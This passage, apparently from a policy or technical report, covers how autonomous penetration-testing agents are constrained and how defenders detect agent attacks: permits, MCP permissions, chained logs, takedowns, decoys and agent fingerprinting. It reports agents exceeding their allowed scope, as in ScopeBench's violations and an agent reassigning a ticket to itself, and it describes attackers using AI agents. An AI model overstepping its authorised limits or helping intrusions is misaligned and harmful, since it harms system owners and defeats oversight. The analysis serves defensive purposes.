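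A tool server can enforce several of these terms by limiting permissions. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP standard that covers tools, lets a server show each user only the tools that the user's permissions allow. The agent in the example would see a tool for fetching web pages but none for running commands. The server would also count the requests and refuse any after the first 10,000.

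A domain name on the approved target list can lead to a computer that the client doesn't own, as with the Cummins website that an outside supplier ran. The client can't authorise an attack on a supplier. A page on an approved site can also redirect the agent to an unapproved one. The firm therefore has to turn the list of names into a list of permitted network addresses and check every request against it, including requests that follow a redirect.

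Limits written into an agent's instructions are much weaker than limits enforced by software. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 testing tasks with a written scope. Depending on the model, they stayed within it in 34 to 87 percent of runs. The range rises to 38 to 96 percent after correcting for the automated transcript judge, which was somewhat too strict. Casual and formal wording produced no consistent difference. The agents could reach the goal only by breaking the rules, so violations should be rarer in a test with a permitted route.

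A type of request that normally only reads data can also change it. In one task, the agent had to check whether an ordinary user could read a restricted support ticket, without changing who owned any ticket. In a run without that limit, the agent used this type of request to reassign the ticket to itself. The client's rule in the earlier example would have allowed the request, so a firm that wants to prevent changes also has to restrict what the agent's account can do on the client's system.

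### Permission, approval and records

Proof of authorisation is meant to stop an agent from starting a test that nobody has approved. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (Dos Santos, 2026) proposes a digitally signed permit that names the client, the tester, the allowed targets and actions, and the dates of the test. The agent framework checks the permit before each action, and nothing the agent reads or decides during the test can expand what it allows.

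Dos Santos compared four other published systems and found that none was described as enforcing authorisation this way, though some may do so. Dos Santos also tested NeuroSploit, the researcher's own tool, which is a competing interest. It rejected altered permits and permits signed with the wrong key, and recognised an expired one. But when the main target was missing from the permit, the tool scouted it anyway and recorded the start of the test as allowed. NeuroSploit signs and checks permits with the same secret key, so a tester who holds the key could sign a permit without the client. Dos Santos recommends giving the signing key only to the client.

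Human approval is optional in MCP. The standard recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't require any particular way of involving people. Approving every request in the example would also be impractical, since 10,000 requests at five seconds each would take almost 14 hours. A firm could let the agent read pages freely and require approval for anything that might change data, but the support ticket shows that this distinction can fail.

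Human supervision doesn't guarantee that an agent stays in scope. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, most testers who used an agent went outside the scope. The agent's assessment of which targets it was allowed to attack sometimes changed during the test, partly in response to what the testers told it, whereas a fixed target list kept outside the model would have stayed the same.

Activity logs let the client check what happened. In ScopeBench, the judge and the automatic checks found 558 violations, but in 331 of them the agent never submitted the forbidden answer. A client who read only the final reports would have missed those. A log can also make later changes visible by storing with each record a short digital fingerprint that depends on the one before:

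$$h_i = H(r_i \parallel h_{i-1})$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the new record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and *H* is a function that gives a different result if either changes. If someone edits record 50, its fingerprint and all later ones stop matching. Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint, so the tester should regularly send the latest one to the client or another outsider. NeuroSploit keeps a chained log but doesn't yet send fingerprints to anyone outside.

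Many tool servers lack basic protections. The authorisation rules in the Model Context Protocol (2025) standard make authorisation optional, but recommend that software using it request only the permissions it needs. The standard's 2026 rules on tools require servers to control access and limit the number of calls, but the standard can't enforce them. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) reported that many servers don't check who is using them and keep few or no logs. A server that a user has already approved can often change what it does without asking again. The NSA recommends isolating each tool, restricting which outside addresses it can contact, and recording every call with the caller's identity.

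### Why an attacker can ignore all this

An attacker who runs the agent framework can remove the permit check or sign a permit for any target. They can approve everything in advance and put the whole internet on the target list. They also do not have to use MCP or keep logs that others can check.

The same limits can still help when someone else runs part of the attacker's set-up. The Chinese-speaking espionage group's agents used an outside search engine for internet-connected systems. The operator of such a service can limit a customer's searches or close the account, whichever AI model the customer uses. That would slow reconnaissance, though an attacker could scan the internet without the service.

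Limits on an agent's access also reduce the harm if an attacker takes over an honest firm's agent. The NSA describes a tool server for GitHub that received access to all of a user's projects, public and private. A malicious tool could use that access to copy private material into a public project. With access to only one project, the server could leak only that project. These limits matter especially to security testing firms, whose agents may hold several clients' passwords and lists of unfixed flaws.

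### What happened with Cobalt Strike

Makers of commercial attack tools can check who their customers are before selling a licence, but this can't stop someone from using a copy whose protection others have removed. Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012, lets testers imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. Criminals got pirated copies of it from illegal marketplaces, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

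Fortra, which bought Cobalt Strike in 2020, has acted against unauthorised copies of the tool. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) announced joint legal and technical action with Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that healthcare organisations use to share security information. Two years later, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80 percent. By then, the partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains. In a police operation in July 2024, investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them.

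These results are encouraging, but they don't show that attacks fell by 80 percent, or at all. Fortra counted copies of its own product and has an interest in showing the product is under control. Some attackers may have hidden their copies better or switched to other software. Microsoft had already reported in 2022 that some were adopting Sliver, a free alternative. A fall in ransomware attacks by former Cobalt Strike users would be better evidence.

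Takedowns can also be too slow to stop an attack. Fortra says the average time from detecting an unauthorised copy to removing it fell to under a week in the US and under two weeks worldwide. The attacker in Google's six-hour case could have finished long before then. Takedowns are more useful against criminals who need the same servers for weeks, as the firewall attacker did.

This approach would be hard to repeat with public agent frameworks. Cobalt Strike has one owner, who can object to every unlicensed copy. Open-source frameworks come with permission to copy them, so there are no unlicensed copies to pursue. Investigators can still take down a server used for attacks, but they need evidence of the attacks, because an authorised tester may be running the same framework on another server.

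### Repositories, exports and public frameworks

Sites that host code can remove a framework or restrict access to it. In March 2021, GitHub removed a researcher's exploit for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software while attackers were using those flaws. Many researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. That June, GitHub published rules that explicitly allow security research with both defensive and offensive uses but let it restrict material that directly supports an attack in progress.

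Removing a published exploit can protect companies that are still patching the flaw, even if it delays attackers by only a few days. Removing an agent framework is less useful, because attackers can use it for as long as it works, and other people may have copied it before anyone reports it. Removal would also take the framework away from defenders who want to study it or test their networks against it.

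In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls, added systems for creating and controlling intrusion software to its control list. When the US proposed rules to carry this out in 2015, security companies and researchers warned that they might need a licence to discuss a flaw with a colleague abroad. The members amended the controls in 2017 to exempt the disclosure of flaws and the response to incidents. The effect on attacks is difficult to measure because no one can observe the intrusions that a refused sale may have prevented.

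Export controls hardly apply to the frameworks used in recent campaigns. The Wassenaar Arrangement exempts software in the public domain, which includes software that anyone may download and pass on. China, where CyberStrikeAI's developer is based, isn't a member. Removing the exemption could require a student who publishes a scanner to check the nationality of everyone who downloads it. Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, has joined the Pall Mall Process, an international initiative on the misuse of intrusion tools, but it concentrates on commercial products.

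Dos Santos's permits are one proposed safeguard for the frameworks themselves. They would help a careful tester avoid mistakes, and might deter someone who tests other people's systems without thinking about permission. They also take work to implement. NeuroSploit has tens of thousands of lines of code, though not all of it concerns these checks, while one of the systems dos Santos compared it with has 630. A skilled attacker could remove the checks from the published code, or ask a coding agent to do it.

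Developers could also require a password on every framework's control panel by default. Snorre found some testers' Cairn panels open to the internet, and a password would have protected those testers' clients. But it would also have hidden the malicious panels, which provided most of what is known about the campaign against online shops. A developer could also offer the framework only as an online service for verified testers. The developer could then close an abuser's account, but outside researchers could no longer inspect the code or rerun experiments, and copies already in circulation would keep working.

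### Defences that don't depend on the model

Network owners can set limits that attackers have no authority to remove. For example, a login page can require a second proof of identity whether a person, a script or an agent enters the password. Recent campaigns include intrusions into networks that lacked these defences.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | A guessed or stolen password is enough to log in | The firewalls that a Russian-speaking attacker entered |
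| Patching | Attackers use a flaw that the software's maker has already fixed | exploit_agent, which builds exploits from updates |
| Separated networks | An intruder in one part of a network can reach the rest | The link from the Mexican water utility's office network to its industrial systems |
| Protected credentials | A password from one system opens another | Firewall settings that contained passwords |
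| Protected backups | An intruder destroys both the data and the copies | The firewall attacker's attempts on backup servers |

Multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password, such as a physical key. It would probably have stopped most of the firewall break-ins. AWS also recommends taking administrators' login pages off the open internet, so that attackers can't reach them to try passwords. Neither measure would have stopped the thefts of access tokens in the ShinyHunters cases, because a token can let its holder in without another login.

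Patching stopped the firewall attacker's exploits, but it has to be quick. Attackers were using the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of its announcement. If a company installs updates every 30 days and a fix can come out at any point in that cycle, the company will still be exposed after four days 87 percent of the time (26 of 30 cases). Companies therefore need to install urgent fixes for internet-facing systems without waiting for the monthly update.

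Separating networks limits how far an intruder gets. Stricter separation at the water utility would have kept Claude from trying passwords on the industrial login. Dragos argues that industrial companies also need to monitor their networks, because AI shortens the time between a breach of the office network and an attempt on the machinery.

Controls that separate users' work can fail even when their design looks sound. For *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI had models test a copy of its own research platform, which was meant to keep users' work apart. An agent with an ordinary researcher's access combined five steps to reach other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this route, which one model found for less than £150. AISI has since repaired it. Defenders can use the persistence that makes agents dangerous, provided they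 have people to check the findings. Having a model read the platform's source code was easy to start, but it produced so many doubtful warnings that it took more of the engineers' time than the other methods.

Protecting credentials matters most after the first break-in. AWS couldn't tell whether the firewall attacker had found one victim's main administrator password in the firewall's settings or the password was just weak. A strong password used nowhere else would have prevented both problems. Companies also need to protect the accounts that software uses, since these often have wide permissions and can log in at night without anyone noticing.

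Backups protect against the destruction of data but not its theft, so they don't help a company whose customer data has appeared online. AWS recommends keeping copies that even an administrator can't alter, since intruders try to gain administrator access. JADEPUFFER's agent discarded the key to the records it had encrypted, so they could have been restored only from a separate copy.

### Decoys

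A decoy is a fake system, file or password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it is suspicious. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested whether decoys add anything once the owner has fixed the real weakness. The target was a small practice service that exposed a working key to its protected records. An agent attacked each of three versions 20 times.

| Version of the service | Records stolen | Agent detected and cut off |
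|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Exposed key removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Fake key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Fixing the weakness prevented all the theft. The decoy prevented no additional theft, but it revealed the attacker and blocked further requests. This could protect other systems that still have weaknesses, though the experiment included no such systems. In two earlier runs with other decoys, a different agent ignored them and took the real key, so decoys are a poor substitute for repairs.

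Ghifiardi ran three further trials in which a legitimate agent worked alongside attacking ones. In one, the legitimate agent used the fake key even though it already had the correct one, and lost its access. Three trials are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but the result undermines the assumption that only intruders touch decoys.

Even a low false-alarm rate could burden a company that uses many agents. Suppose it has 10,000 legitimate agent sessions and ten attacks a month. If the decoys flag 95 percent of the attacks and 1 percent of the legitimate sessions, they will raise about 110 alarms, of which only nine or ten are real. Staff would have to check each one, or the company would have to accept sometimes blocking its own software. Ghifiardi's system limited the damage from false alarms by blocking a client for only 15 minutes.

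These results come from one artificial service and two small models, so a stronger agent might treat the decoys differently. Ghifiardi, an independent researcher, used a free decoy program and models that ran on a personal computer. Limits on publishing security software could also make this kind of defensive research harder.

Agents can also recognise some decoys. *Honeyval* (2026) compared fake web services that follow fixed rules with others in which a language model writes the replies. Agents identified the rule-based services at a very high rate and the model-run ones less often. Most agents also spent longer on the model-run services, which gives defenders more to learn from.

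### Recognising an agent by its behaviour

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) used decoy services to identify the attacking software. They picked the right model out of 15 about 90 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for random guessing. In a separate test with four agent programs, they picked the right one 92 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Investigators could use these identifications to link attacks on different victims, or to decide which developer to ask for help.

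Neither figure measures how often the method would detect an attack. Pasquini and colleagues did not measure how often it would falsely flag ordinary users, which could happen if a company's own agent runs on the same model as an attacker's. Their tests also covered a fixed list of models, and an attacker may use one that isn't on it.

When AISI tested its research platform, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, and a more advanced system flagged some of it as unusual. The test shows that buying an alerting system isn't enough to catch an agent, even one that makes no special effort to hide. AISI didn't give the advanced system's detection rate or number of false alarms, so the test can't show how well that system would work in a busy company.

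Lists of known attack software don't distinguish intruders from authorised testers, who use the same programs. AWS advises defenders to look for unusual behaviour instead, such as a login from an unexpected country or an account that suddenly requests everyone's passwords. These signs don't depend on whether the intruder uses AI.

Detection also has to lead to a quick response. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) quotes Hultquist, Google's chief analyst, predicting that criminals will prefer "attacks that are faster than we can respond to". In Ghifiardi's cloud test, an automated system blocked an attacker within about 0.3 seconds of its login to a decoy, while a legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests. A person who has to read the alert first can't respond that quickly. Automatic blocking is easiest to justify where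 a mistaken block does little harm and is easy to undo. A hospital might accept automatic blocking for a reporting program but not for the system that delivers test results to doctors.
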